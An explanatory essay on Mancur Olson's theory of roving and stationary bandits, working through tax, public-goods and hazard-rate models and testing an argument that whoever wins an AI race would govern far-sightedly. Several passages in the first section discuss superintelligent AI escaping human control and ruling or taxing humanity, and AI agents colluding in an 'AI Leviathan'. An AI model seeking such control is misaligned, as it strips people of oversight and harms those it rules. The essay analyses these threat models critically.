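# Roving and stationary bandits, and whether secure power makes rulers far-sighted

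## What roving and stationary bandits are, and the question about AI

The terms "roving bandit" and "stationary bandit" come from a theory of government by the American economist Mancur Olson. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, with no stake in what his victims produce later. A stationary bandit holds a territory, monopolises theft there, and steals through regular taxes. Olson used the pair to explain why most large societies have had governments rather than anarchy, and why some absolute rulers build up the countries they tax while others strip them. He argued that a ruler has much more reason to look after what he will tax next year if he expects to keep his throne than if he expects to lose it.

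Olson wrote about warlords, kings and dictators, but a similar argument can be made about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and states that race to build powerful AI may behave short-sightedly because each fears losing to the others. If that fear is the cause, the argument goes, the short-sightedness should end once one company, state or AI system has won and has nothing left to fear.

### Feng Yu-hsiang and White Wolf

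In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) recalls that he found the idea for his theory by chance while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They had led armed bands to conquer territory and appointed themselves its lords, and they taxed the population heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, stood out for how much he used his army to suppress bandits. He fought, among others, a man known as White Wolf, who led a fairly large army of his own. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred Feng to the roving bandits.

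This preference seems odd at first, because White Wolf's men robbed a place and left, while Feng robbed the same people year after year. Feng had no better claim to legitimacy than the bandits, and on Olson's account his thefts differed from theirs only in form, as continuing taxation instead of occasional plunder.

Where roving bandits come and go, people have little reason to grow, build or store anything that the next band could carry off, so they produce little and the bandits find little to steal. Feng kept other thieves out and took his share as a regular tax. People who know they will keep the rest have a reason to produce more. This can benefit the bandit too, because a share of a large output may be worth more than all of a tiny one. Olson calls this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's phrase for self-interest that unintentionally serves other people. In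 Olson's terms, the settled bandit has acquired an encompassing interest, a stake in the society's total income large enough to make him count much of the gain or loss his acts cause.

The historical White Wolf, Bai Lang, differs a little from Olson's account. He fought in 1913 and 1914, some years before the decade Olson describes, and many commanders besides Feng helped hunt him down. He wanted loot, but he also opposed President Yuan Shikai. Near his home in western Henan, he handed out grain and attacked the gentry, and many peasants supported him. He had less support farther from home, and late in the campaign his men turned to looting and massacre. He was therefore a roving bandit with a home district. Olson uses the two men only to illustrate two types, which don't depend on these details.

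### Patience and security

Feng's subjects were better off only as long as Feng had a reason to care about next year's harvest. He could lose that reason in two different ways, and people use everyday words such as "short-sighted" for both.

Time preference is how much less an actor values a later benefit than an equal earlier one, apart from any risk of losing it. It is stronger in a spendthrift than in a patient saver. The hazard rate is the chance that an actor who still holds power will lose it in a given year. A ruler who faces a coup every other year has a high hazard rate, however patient he is. Time preference and the hazard rate together determine a ruler's time horizon, which is how far ahead he takes consequences into account.

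The risk of losing power can make a patient ruler act like an impatient one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler can seize a village's whole herd today and sell it for 100 coins, or leave it alone and take 20 coins a year in milk and calves for as long as he rules. He values a coin next year at 95 per cent of a coin now. If nobody can depose him, the yearly takings, including this year's, are worth 400 coins to him now (20 divided by 0.05), so he leaves the herd alone. If he has an even chance each year of losing power, he values a coin due next year at only 47.5 per cent of a coin now, because half the time somebody else will collect it. The yearly takings are then worth about 38 coins, so he seizes the herd, although he is as patient as before.

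Now suppose a second ruler is perfectly safe but values next year's coin at only 75 per cent of today's. The stream is worth 80 coins to him, so he seizes the herd too. A villager would see no difference between the two rulers, but removing the danger would change only the patient one's behaviour. This matters for any argument that security makes rulers far-sighted.

Secure tenure means a hold on power with a low hazard rate that the ruler himself believes to be low. His belief matters because he acts on the odds as he sees them. A king who is safe but imagines plots everywhere may well plunder, while one who is about to fall keeps planting orchards if he suspects nothing. The ruler's hold must also be on a particular territory. Olson points out in a note that a warlord may be sure of ruling some territory without knowing which, because war keeps moving his borders. His horizon for any given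 village is then short, and in the extreme case he is a roving bandit again.

### The argument about AI in six premises

The AI argument replaces the warlords with the competitors in an AI race and replaces Feng with whoever wins it. Laid out in full it needs six premises:

1. Competition makes each competitor's hold on power insecure.
2. Insecurity makes short-sighted conduct pay.
3. Competition ends with one agent or coalition in control.
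4. The winner is secure.
5. A secure winner plans far ahead.
6. Its planning benefits those it rules.

The list is a reconstruction from the work of different writers on advanced AI. They usually make these points for their own purposes, and several would object to how the full argument uses what they wrote.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper about the rivalry between the United States and China, discusses the insecurity in premise 1. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI-driven technological revolution could leave states unsure where the balance of power lies and afraid that a rival will overtake them. Some writers think that whoever first reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. Even if they are wrong, the possibility may be enough to start an arms race. The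 paper also describes the kind of conduct premise 2 refers to. Trying to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices, and fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety and co-operation first and to avoid provoking a race at all; they do not conclude that someone had better win it.

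Premise 3 describes a consolidation, in which several rival powers give way to one agent or coalition that controls the whole domain. If the domain is the world, the result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Rendall and colleagues allow that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the extreme case in which one country, company or even person ends up with almost all global power.

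MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason for premise 4. A dictator today depends on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow him. If AI systems that obeyed the dictator did the work of the army and the bureaucracy, he would no longer need the supporters, which would remove one of the main ways dictators fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse present this as a danger. In the six-premise argument, it is a step towards good government, because a ruler who cannot be overthrown is supposedly free to think about the future.

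*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It applies Olson directly to a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants things that humans make. Thompson argues that if such a system has no rivals for control of humanity and is patient enough, it will tax people instead of taking everything they have, because what it can take tomorrow depends on what they produce tomorrow. This covers much of premises 5 and 6. However, Thompson expects the system to be patient mainly because a digital mind can make backups and has no natural lifespan, whereas premise 5 attributes patience to security.

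Thompson also leaves out how competition would give way to control by one AI. The paper ranks several situations by how well people do in them. People do better under rival AIs than under a monopolist if they can move between them, because an AI that takes too much drives its producers away. They do worse than under a monopolist where a powerful AI has no long-term stake in them, as could happen when many AIs each have only a tenuous claim to what people own. On that ranking, whether people gain when one AI takes over depends on which kind of competition it replaces, but the ranking does not show whether any competition would give way to a monopoly.

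### Where the chain can break

Splitting the argument up is useful because a reader can accept some premises and reject others. Someone might agree that racing makes AI companies careless (premises 1 and 2) but expect the race to go on indefinitely or end in a stable balance among several powers. If so, premise 3 is false, and the last three premises don't apply because there is no winner. Someone else might accept premise 3 but reject premise 4, expecting a winner who constantly fears a coup, a leak or a new rival.

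Premise 5 is easy to confuse with premise 2, but it doesn't follow from premise 2 alone. Under premise 2, insecurity is enough to make a ruler act short-sightedly. Other causes are still possible, such as the impatience of the safe ruler with the herd. Premise 5 requires the further assumption that once the fear is gone, no other cause remains, or at least none strong enough to matter.

Premise 6 is also separate from the premises before it. Planning far ahead means giving weight to later outcomes, but it doesn't determine which outcomes an actor wants. A farmer who plans twenty years ahead may plan to keep his sheep healthy or to replace them with a forest. In Olson's account, the ruler's plans are good for his subjects because he lives off what they produce. An argument about AI needs a comparable reason why the AI's plans would be good for people.

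### Who the winner might be

"One agent or coalition" in premise 3 covers three kinds of actor, and a premise that is plausible for one may be much less plausible for another.

The winner may be a developer or a state that uses AI. In that case people rule and AI is their instrument, as with the dictator who has a loyal automated army. Such a ruler has a human temperament and, as far as anyone now knows, a human lifespan, so he may worry about the succession. He may also have to worry about the AI itself, since an instrument that strong could remove him.

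A coalition of developers or states could also win, for instance by pooling its members' AI programmes and shutting everyone else out. The coalition may be secure against outsiders while each member fears that the others will expel it. A member in that position may behave like Olson's insecure autocrat, even though the coalition would gain from patience. AI systems might form coalitions too. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines many AI agents whose conflicts resemble a state of nature, and which then delegate their power to a common body in exchange for protection and order. He calls this body an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. Hendrycks offers it as a defence against a malicious AI and grants that it brings its own risks, including collusion and the concentration of power.

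Finally, an AI system may act for itself. Rendall and colleagues distinguish this case from victory by a state. If superintelligence escapes human control, it might become the ruler in the hierarchy, and they consider any analysis that ignores this possibility drastically incomplete. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, contrasts a world in which one AI takes all the power with a world of many competing AIs. A single AI with all the power would face no checks and balances, he notes, so everything would depend on its values. He expects AIs to be immortal and to have long time horizons, as premise 5 requires, but he lists this among the things that could go wrong. An AI devoted to a single goal may have little to gain from trade with anyone whose goals differ, and immortality would give it a very long time to pursue that goal.

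## Why a ruler who owns the whole take leaves people something

A ruler who wants as much as possible from his subjects still has a reason to leave them part of what they produce, if they produce less when he takes more and nobody else is taking from them at the same time. This is true even if he is neither kind nor patient.

As a student, Olson read about a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy who held that monarchy is the best government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson concedes that an owner has this incentive, but he thinks the comparison with a house is misleading. An absolute ruler in effect owns all the wealth in the country, including people's capacity to work, and can charge a monopoly price for all of it. He therefore has reason both to keep the country in repair and to charge people a great deal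 for living there. Olson and the economist Martin McGuire later worked out formally how the two incentives combine in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In their model, the ruler's stake in his subjects' output limits what he takes and leads him to pay for public goods.

### The tax rate and the spending

The ruler in the model sets a tax rate, t, and decides how much to spend on public goods, G. These include order, roads and courts, which raise the amount everyone can produce. He keeps the remaining revenue.

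An example with round numbers shows how he chooses. It is a scaled-up version of one in Azfar and McGuire (2001), *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. Suppose that potential income, which is what people would produce if no tax discouraged them, is 40√G. The square root means that each extra coin of public spending adds less than the one before. Suppose also that at tax rate t people produce only the share (1 − t) of that potential, because work pays them less. Then:

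- actual income = (1 − t) × 40√G
- the ruler's revenue = t × (1 − t) × 40√G
- the ruler's net gain = t × (1 − t) × 40√G − G

If people produce a share 1 − t of their potential income at tax rate t, the ruler collects t(1 − t) of that potential. At 30 per cent, they produce 70 per cent of their potential and he collects 21 per cent of it. At 80 per cent, they produce 20 per cent and he collects 16 per cent. At 100 per cent, they produce nothing. His revenue is highest at a rate of one half, where he collects a quarter of potential income, so he sets that rate. The best rate is the same whatever he spends, because public spending raises the revenue from every tax rate in the same proportion.

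With the rate settled, his net gain is 10√G − G. One more coin of spending brings him 5/√G coins of revenue, so he keeps spending until that figure falls to one, at G = 25. Potential income is then 200 and actual income is 100. He collects 50, spends 25 and keeps 25, and his subjects are left with 50.

The ruler's encompassing interest in this economy is one half. He receives half of any change in total income, so he counts half of the gain or loss he causes. He therefore builds roads, but too few of them. His last coin of spending raises income by two coins and returns one to him. If he raised spending from 25 to 36, income would rise from 100 to 120 and his subjects would have 10 more coins to live on. He doesn't do it because he would spend 11 more coins to collect only 10 more.

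Olson calls the general pattern the reciprocal rule. Someone who receives a given share of national income stops spending on public goods when the last coin spent raises national income by the reciprocal of that share, which is two coins for a share of one half and three for a share of one third.

The rule applies to taxing as well as spending. Suppose the ruler considers raising the rate slightly above one half, enough to bring in one more coin if people kept producing as before. They produce less, and income falls by two coins. He loses half of that in tax, which cancels the coin he gained. So he stops at one half, where the tax already causes his subjects heavy losses and a further increase would start to reduce his own revenue.

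The rate of one half depends on the assumption about how people respond. If they cut back harder and produce only (1 − t)² of their potential, the ruler's best rate falls to one third. If they would produce the same amount whatever he took, it rises to 100 per cent. In this model, his subjects' only protection is that they can produce less, so he leaves them only what he must to keep them producing.

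Olson believes that real autocrats have raised taxes to the point where any further increase would shrink the take. He names the Bourbon kings of France on the eve of the Revolution, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire. The rulers in these cases were desperate for revenue, but a king who collects all he can may still be well below that point because his officials cannot collect more. It is hard to tell which limit he had reached just from how hard he squeezed his subjects.

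### Rulers who also earn a living

The autocrat in the example cares about his subjects' income only because he taxes it. Members of a ruling majority also work, trade and own property, so a tax that discourages production reduces both their tax revenue and their own earnings.

A ruling majority earns income in the market as well as collecting taxes, so it has a reason to tax less than an autocrat even if it is just as selfish. The autocrat's rate maximizes revenue, so a very small cut from that rate loses almost no revenue, but it does raise people's income. The autocrat gets nothing from this, while the majority earns more in the market and collects almost as much tax as before. The majority therefore chooses a lower rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority acting in its own interest necessarily redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does.

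In the same economy, a ruling group that earns a third of all market income maximizes the sum of its after-tax earnings and any tax revenue left after public spending. Its best choice is a tax rate of one quarter and public spending of 56.25. Income rises to 225, and the tax raises exactly 56.25, which leaves no surplus for the group. Its after-tax earnings are also 56.25, compared with about 42 in earnings and surplus under the autocrat's tax and spending. The combined after-tax earnings of everyone outside the group rise by more, from about 33 to 112.5.

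A group with a still larger stake makes the same choice here. It would like lower taxes, but it needs the revenue for public goods. McGuire and Olson call such an interest "super-encompassing". It redistributes nothing to itself and supplies public goods at the ideal level. People outside the group fare as well as if the government answered to them. The one-third threshold applies only to this example.

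The same logic makes narrow interests dangerous. A typical American lobby, Olson notes, represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. A democracy divided among lobbies or small parties may have no government with an encompassing interest, so Olson doesn't claim that every democracy redistributes less than every dictatorship.

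In the appendix to Kammas and Sarantides (2019), *Do dictatorships redistribute more?*, the ruler taxes a growing economy and values both citizens' consumption and his own spoils. The more weight he gives to citizens' consumption, the lower the tax rate he picks and the larger the share of revenue he spends on productive services. His patience stays the same throughout, so the whole change comes from the size of his stake. The paper calls the weight on citizens' consumption "essentially ad hoc", a convenient way to describe rulers who are neither wholly selfish nor wholly benevolent.

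The claim about public goods is less robust than the claim about taxes. In the model in McGuire (2015), *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, people choose how much to work, and taxes affect that choice by reducing both their income and their reward for each hour. A grasping ruler may then supply more public goods than a benevolent one, because his taxes shrink the economy he lives off so much that he gains by investing more to make up some of the loss. Generous public works are therefore weak evidence that a ruler takes little for himself.

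The blog post *An Olsonian puzzle* compares 162 countries and finds that the more democratic ones have larger public sectors. It estimates that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 per cent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 per cent. Tax burdens show the same pattern. This counts against a simple prediction that democracies tax less. It counts less against the theory's claim about what rulers take for themselves, because the size of a budget doesn't show whether it pays for schools or palaces, and an autocrat can take a good deal that never appears in a budget. Still, democracies also spend heavily on transfers such as pensions, and a theory in which encompassing majorities take little for themselves has to account for those.

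### Several takers of the same income

The lone autocrat may instead face a rival who taxes the same people. Neither can keep the other out, and each sets his own rate to collect as much as he can.

If the rival takes a third of output and the first man takes a share t, people produce (2/3 − t) of their potential. The first man collects t(2/3 − t) of that potential, which is highest at t = 1/3. The rival faces the same choice and also takes a third. Together they take two thirds of output, and people produce only a third of what they could. With n takers, each takes 1/(n + 1) of output, and people produce 1/(n + 1) of their potential.

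The table holds public spending at 25, so that potential income is always 200.

| Takers | Rate each sets | Actual income | Takers' total revenue | Left to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 1.7 |

Each of the ten takers charges a low rate, but together they nearly destroy the economy. A taker who raises his rate gets all the extra tax, but the fall in production also reduces what the others collect, and he ignores their loss. Together, the takers end up poorer than a single autocrat would be.

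Public spending suffers even more, because each of two takers gets back only a ninth of any rise in potential income, compared with a quarter for the lone autocrat. If they have to pay for public goods out of their own revenue, neither will add anything once total spending reaches about 5, and actual income drops to about 30. With ten takers, spending falls almost to zero and income falls below one.

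Azfar and McGuire compare competing warlords to an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers who together make less profit than a monopolist would. The comparison fits the warlords but not their victims. Customers gain when shops undercut each other because they can buy from the cheapest, but a peasant who owes tax to two warlords has to pay both. As in Thompson's ranking of AI rulers, competition would help the peasant only if he could move to whichever warlord took less.

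Adding a second tax to the autocrat's leaves people worse off even if the proceeds are spent entirely on them. Azfar and McGuire imagine an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government, which may tax its citizens and spend all the proceeds on public goods for them. They find that this government would choose neither to tax nor to spend. In the example above, a provincial tax of 1 per cent on top of the autocrat's 50 would raise about one coin. Spending that coin would raise income by two coins, but the tax would discourage two coins' worth of production. Income would stay at 100, and people would be a coin poorer for having paid the tax. The result assumes that the autocrat does not change his own tax and spending, and it can fail if the province is much better than he is at supplying some public good.

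Corrupt officials can do the same kind of damage as rival warlords. A trader who needs permits from five offices may have to bribe all five, and an official who raises his price ignores the bribes that the other four lose if the trader gives up. In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue that weak governments that do not control their agencies have very high levels of corruption. They also argue that bribery distorts an economy much more than taxation does, because officials have to keep it secret.

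### One owner and a long horizon

If one of the two takers drives out the other and public spending stays the same, income rises from 66.7 to 100 and the people keep more than twice as much as before. This happens even if the winner is no more patient than he was and does not feel safe.

The calculation cannot explain why a ruler would become more far-sighted, because it does not include the future. McGuire states that his version has no explicit time dimension, and he leaves aside how far ahead the government plans. A ruler might also seize capital, such as herds and machines, for quick gain at the expense of later years. Azfar and McGuire explain in a note that one can exclude this by assuming either that every ruler looks ahead indefinitely or that there is no capital to seize. Under either assumption, the model cannot show what happens when a ruler starts to plan more or less far ahead.

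Consolidation can therefore bring two separate gains. One comes from unified ownership, because a single taker takes into account the losses that several takers would have imposed on each other. The other comes from a longer horizon, if the survivor now expects to be there to collect next year's taxes. Either gain can occur without the other. Two dukes who share a toll road and are certain to hold their titles for life may still overcharge, because each ignores the other's losses. A lone tyrant who expects to fall by spring shares the tolls with nobody, so he has no reason to charge more than the rate that brings in the most revenue. He may still sell a bridge on the road, because he doesn't expect to be there to collect later tolls.

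The two gains are partly connected, because patient takers can achieve some of what a merger would. Suppose two takers agree to charge a quarter each, which adds up to the lone autocrat's rate. With public spending at 25, each collects 25 a year. A cheat does best by raising his rate to three eighths, which brings him 28.1 this year. If the bargain then ends permanently, he collects 22.2 a year afterwards. Cheating pays only if he values a coin next year at less than about 53 per cent of a coin now. The ruler with the village herd, who had an even chance each year of losing power, valued it at 47.5 per cent, so he would cheat. Without that danger, he would value it at 95 per cent and keep the bargain.

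So security could produce restraint among rivals without any of them winning, at least where they are few and can see each other's rates. In the argument about AI, the winner of the race would become the only taker and lose its fear of rivals at the same time. If people then fared better, it might be only because they no longer faced overlapping claims, and premise 5, that a secure winner plans far ahead, could still be false. And if fear of rivals caused the harm, making all the competitors more secure might remove that fear without anyone taking control.

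### Whether people are better off than under anarchy

Olson objects to writers who call the autocratic state "predatory". He compares an autocrat to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle because he owns the herd and lives off its growth. A wolf preying on elk has no such reason to spare one, because another wolf would eat it. Olson concludes that people are better off under an autocrat than under anarchy, even though the autocrat taxes them as hard as he profitably can.

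The formal model gives this conclusion little independent support. In Azfar and McGuire's version, as in the example of 40√G, people produce nothing without public goods, so any ruler who leaves them anything improves on anarchy. Real people without a government grow food, hide it, defend it and trade with their neighbours, with success that varies from place to place.

Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, model a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and find that it can leave both output and popular welfare lower than either organised banditry or anarchy. The rulers may well provide protection and other public goods, so the state looks from outside like one that people might have agreed to. But the ability to provide these goods can itself leave people worse off once the rulers adjust their taxes. The rulers also choose the goods that raise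 revenue, which may not be the ones people most need.

A simpler case than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose farmers could produce 100 coins' worth of food, and roving bandits find a quarter of the farms each year and strip them. If farmers respond to the risk as they would to a 25 per cent tax, they produce 75 and on average keep 56. Now a ruler expels the bandits and builds a road, which raises potential output to 150. The road also lets his tax collectors reach every farm. He sets his rate at one half, so farmers again produce 75 but keep only 37.5. The ruler has supplied two public goods, yet his subjects keep a third less than before. For them to break even, he would have to raise potential output to 225.

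White Wolf's men could take everything a family owned, but farmers had some protection because the bandits could not be everywhere. A ruler who can assess every field may take less from each family he reaches and still take more in all. People therefore gain from Olson's stationary bandit only if the order he provides raises production by enough to outweigh his greater reach. If roving bandits leave people almost no reason to plant, as Olson assumes, even a greedy ruler easily meets this condition. Moselle and Polak prove that a ruler can fail to meet it, which refutes the claim that people always gain but doesn't tell us how often real rulers fail.

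Moselle and Polak find that even a weak state, still in transition from banditry, can be bad for output and welfare. A corrupt state that makes side deals with the bandits is especially bad. It sells them the right to plunder, so its subjects have to support both the ruler and the bandits.

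## How the risk of losing power shortens a ruler's horizon

McGuire and Olson's model leaves out the seizure of herds, machines and other capital. According to Olson, a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it would yield over the time he expects to rule.

His extreme case is an autocrat who only wants to get through the next year. Few durable assets yield their full value in tax within a year, so this ruler gains by taking almost anything he can carry off or sell.

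### When a mill is worth seizing

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mill pays 5 coins a year in tax and that the ruler could seize the mill and sell it for 100. The future tax's value to him depends on his time preference, measured by an interest rate, r, and on his hazard rate, h. If both stay constant, the tax is worth about 5/(r + h) coins to him now. The rates add together because each makes next year's coin worth less to him.

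Suppose a ruler can either seize a mill, which gains him 100 coins, or tax it at 5 coins a year. If he discounts future income at 3 per cent a year and faces a yearly risk h of losing power, the tax is worth 5/(0.03 + h) coins to him today. When h is 2 per cent, he can expect about fifty more years in power, and the tax is worth 100 coins, the same as seizing the mill. When h is 20 per cent, he can expect about five more years, and the tax is worth only about 22 coins, so he gains about 78 coins more by seizing the mill.

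More generally, he gains by seizing an asset if h is greater than the asset's yearly tax, as a percentage of its price, minus r. For the mill this threshold is 5 − 3, or 2 per cent. A flock of hens worth 20 coins that also pays 5 a year has a threshold of 25 − 3, or 22 per cent. A ruler with a hazard rate of 20 per cent therefore takes the mill and leaves the hens. As a ruler becomes less secure, he seizes mills, canals and orchards before he seizes things that repay their cost quickly.

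People who expect the ruler to seize mills will not build them. This worsens the damage from a ruler's short horizon, because an economy needs long-lived investments to reach its highest income. Olson adds that the subjects of a far-sighted autocrat may also hold back from investing, because someone with a shorter horizon may replace him.

The calculation assumes that the ruler can sell the mill for 100 coins, which may be hard if buyers expect him to seize it again. But at a hazard rate of 20 per cent, he gains from any price above 22 coins. He must also be able to spend the money at once or keep it after he falls. If he ran the mill himself, he would lose it along with his throne. The calculation also assumes that seizing the mill does not change his chance of staying in power.

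A ruler can break his word to lenders for the same reason. If he owes 100 coins, refusing to pay saves him 100 now, but he loses access to future loans. If being able to borrow is worth 5 coins a year to him, the numbers are the same as for the mill, and he defaults once his hazard rate passes 2 per cent. Debasing the coinage also brings an early gain and a later loss. He mints coins with less silver and spends the silver he saves, but prices rise and people pay their taxes in the debased coins. Printing money has the same effect, because inflation takes value from everyone who holds cash.

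Olson thinks the historical examples of confiscation, default and debasement are almost countless. They show that rulers often acted as his rule predicts, but other causes could produce the same acts. A king who expects to reign for decades may still debase his coins to pay for a war.

### One mill or all ten

Seizing one mill may frighten the owners of the others. Suppose there are ten such mills, the ruler's hazard rate is 20 per cent, and after any seizure the remaining owners abandon their mills and never pay tax again. The tax from all ten is worth about 217 coins to him. He loses that sum whether he seizes one mill and gains 100 coins or seizes all ten and gains 1,000. Because the other mills will pay no more tax once he has taken the first, an insecure ruler who plunders does best to take everything at once.

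The owners' fear protects them only if the ruler is slow. If his soldiers can reach just two mills before the other owners carry off their millstones, he would gain 200 coins by seizing the two but lose 217, so he leaves all ten alone. If the soldiers can reach every mill, he gains from seizing them all at any hazard rate above 2 per cent, the same threshold as with a single mill.

The assumption of total and permanent panic is extreme. If the ruler can present a seizure as the punishment of one traitor, other owners may go on paying, which would let him seize property from one owner at a time. Ten mills sold together may also fetch less than 100 each, but he still gains if they fetch more than about 22 each.

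### Four sources of a short horizon

Impatience alone can shorten a ruler's horizon, as it did for the safe ruler who seized the village herd.

The risk of overthrow works through h. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, calculated how often autocrats faced coup attempts between 1948 and 1982. The chance of an attempt, successful or not, was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth. The hazard rate is lower than these figures because some attempts fail, but a ruler whose temperament never changed could still have good reason to plunder in his first year and hold back in his tenth.

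They explain the decline by arguing that an autocrat's power depends on what his officers expect of each other. An officer who believes nearly all the others will obey has little choice but to obey too. When a man has just declared himself ruler, nobody knows what the others will do. The longer he gives orders and people follow them, the more everyone takes obedience for granted, and the safer he becomes.

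Uncertain borders can have the same effect on a warlord who is sure he will rule somewhere but not where. If the valley with the mill has a 20 per cent chance each year of passing to a neighbour, the mill's tax is again worth only about 22 coins to the warlord. He may win another valley in exchange, so his total income need not fall, but his neighbour now collects the tax from any mill he spared in the lost valley.

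Olson infers that settled rule has the greatest advantage over roving banditry where a ruler has natural frontiers he can defend. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who argued that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland hemmed in by deserts, mountains or coasts. This pattern fits Olson's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the same geography made it hard for defeated people to leave, and that may be why rulers were able to build states there.

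Even a ruler with nobody to fear will die, and if he has no heir he may not care what happens afterwards. Clague and colleagues think that old age matters less than the risk of a coup. They note that even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five years longer. But in the example of the mill, a life expectancy of five years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 20 per cent, which is high enough for the ruler to seize the mill.

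Consolidation removes only some of the causes of a ruler's short horizon. A power that has defeated all its rivals no longer has to fear invasion or shifting borders, but its leader may still be impatient, childless or afraid of his own officers.

### Why subjects might want a dynasty

Olson remarks that a king's subjects have good reason to mean it when they wish him a long life. A king who expects his son to succeed him, and cares about the succession, may also think about the time after his own death.

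An ageing king with no rivals may still have a 10 per cent chance of dying each year. With r at 3 per cent, the mill's tax during his own life is worth 5/0.13, or about 38 coins, so he seizes the mill. His choice changes if his descendants will hold the throne for ever and he values a coin of theirs at half a coin of his own. At full value, the endless stream of tax would be worth about 167 coins. The part that comes after his death is the difference, about 128 coins, and he counts half of it. The tax is therefore worth about 103 coins to him, and he leaves the mill alone.

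Dynastic succession also helps prevent fights over the throne. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate an independent body with the power to install his successor, because it could use the same power to remove him. Autocracies are therefore prone to succession crises. Olson thinks a society may benefit if everyone agrees in advance who will rule next, even though the king's son is almost certainly not the most talented candidate.

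Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability* that the elite have little reason to stay loyal to a ruler without a successor, because he cannot reward them after he dies. But if he appoints one, the successor has both the means and a motive to push him aside. They argue that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, solves this problem because a young heir can wait for the throne.

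Lacking an heir can raise a ruler's risk of losing power during his lifetime. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a study of 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. Those with primogeniture had fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and depositions, and longer reigns. Stable monarchies may have found it easier to adopt primogeniture, so this pattern alone does not show how much of their stability came from it.

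Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, tested Olson's claim on leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. Hereditary leaders stayed in office for 11.5 years on average, compared with 5 for other leaders. They also took office younger, at about 42 rather than 53, which may explain part of the difference.

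In their figures, hereditary rule went with faster economic growth only where courts, legislatures or other bodies had little power to restrain the leader. In those cases, growth averaged about 2 per cent a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89 per cent under others. Where restraints were strong, growth was about 2 per cent under both kinds of leader. This fits the idea that a dynasty can partly replace other limits on a ruler.

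However, Besley and Reynal-Querol propose that a ruler governs well because his family could lose the throne, whereas Olson credits the security of the dynasty. In their model, governing well is a burden that the ruler would accept to see his child succeed him. The people who choose the next ruler keep the family in power only if he has governed well. If the child were certain to inherit, the ruler would have no reason to govern well. Besley and Reynal-Querol also find that hereditary rule is more likely to end when growth has been poor. This favours their explanation, although a weak economy might bring down a dynasty even if nobody blamed the ruler for it.

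### Plunder as a way to stay in power

A ruler may plunder because he expects to lose the later tax anyway, but he may also do it to stay in power. Clague and colleagues mention that confiscation, default and printing money all bring in resources he can use to try to keep his throne. Grossman (1999), in *Kleptocracy and Revolutions*, treats revolutions as contests between rival kleptocrats, in which success depends on how effective the insurgents are expected to be against the ruler's soldiers. A ruler who can pay for more soldiers may deter a revolution.

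This motive can make even a patient ruler plunder. Suppose he has the ten mills, an interest rate of 3 per cent, and an army that is about to mutiny. He has an even chance of losing power for good unless he pays the soldiers 100 coins today. If he survives, he will be perfectly safe, and the tax from each mill will be worth 167 coins to him.

- If he does nothing, he has half a chance of keeping ten mills' tax, worth 833 coins to him.
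- If he strips all ten mills, he gets 1,000.
- If he seizes one mill and pays the soldiers, he keeps the tax from the other nine, worth 1,500.

Seizing the mill is the ruler's best choice, provided that the other owners don't panic. He does it because he values the future and needs money to stay in power long enough to benefit from it. A more patient ruler values the throne more and would pay more to keep it.

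An outsider would see an insecure ruler seizing property in either case, but the remedy may differ. In this example, a loan of 100 coins would save the mill. It would not if the ruler expected to fall whatever he did, because he could take both the loan and the mill. Old age also distinguishes the two motives. Clague and colleagues point out that a ruler can spend a great deal on preventing a coup or preparing a luxurious exile, but can usefully spend only a limited amount on postponing a natural death.

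### When a ruler's conduct changes his chances

The calculation for the mill assumes that the ruler's actions don't affect the hazard rate. But seizing mills makes enemies, and taxing lightly may win support, so his risk of losing power depends partly on how he rules. Fear of losing power can therefore give him a reason for restraint.

Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, model a ruler who wants to collect as much revenue as he can while he is in power. People divide their time between work he can tax and work he cannot. His chance of staying in power each year depends on the general stability of the political system and on how well off people expect to be under him compared with a rival. A lower tax brings in less this year but improves his chance of being there to collect taxes next year.

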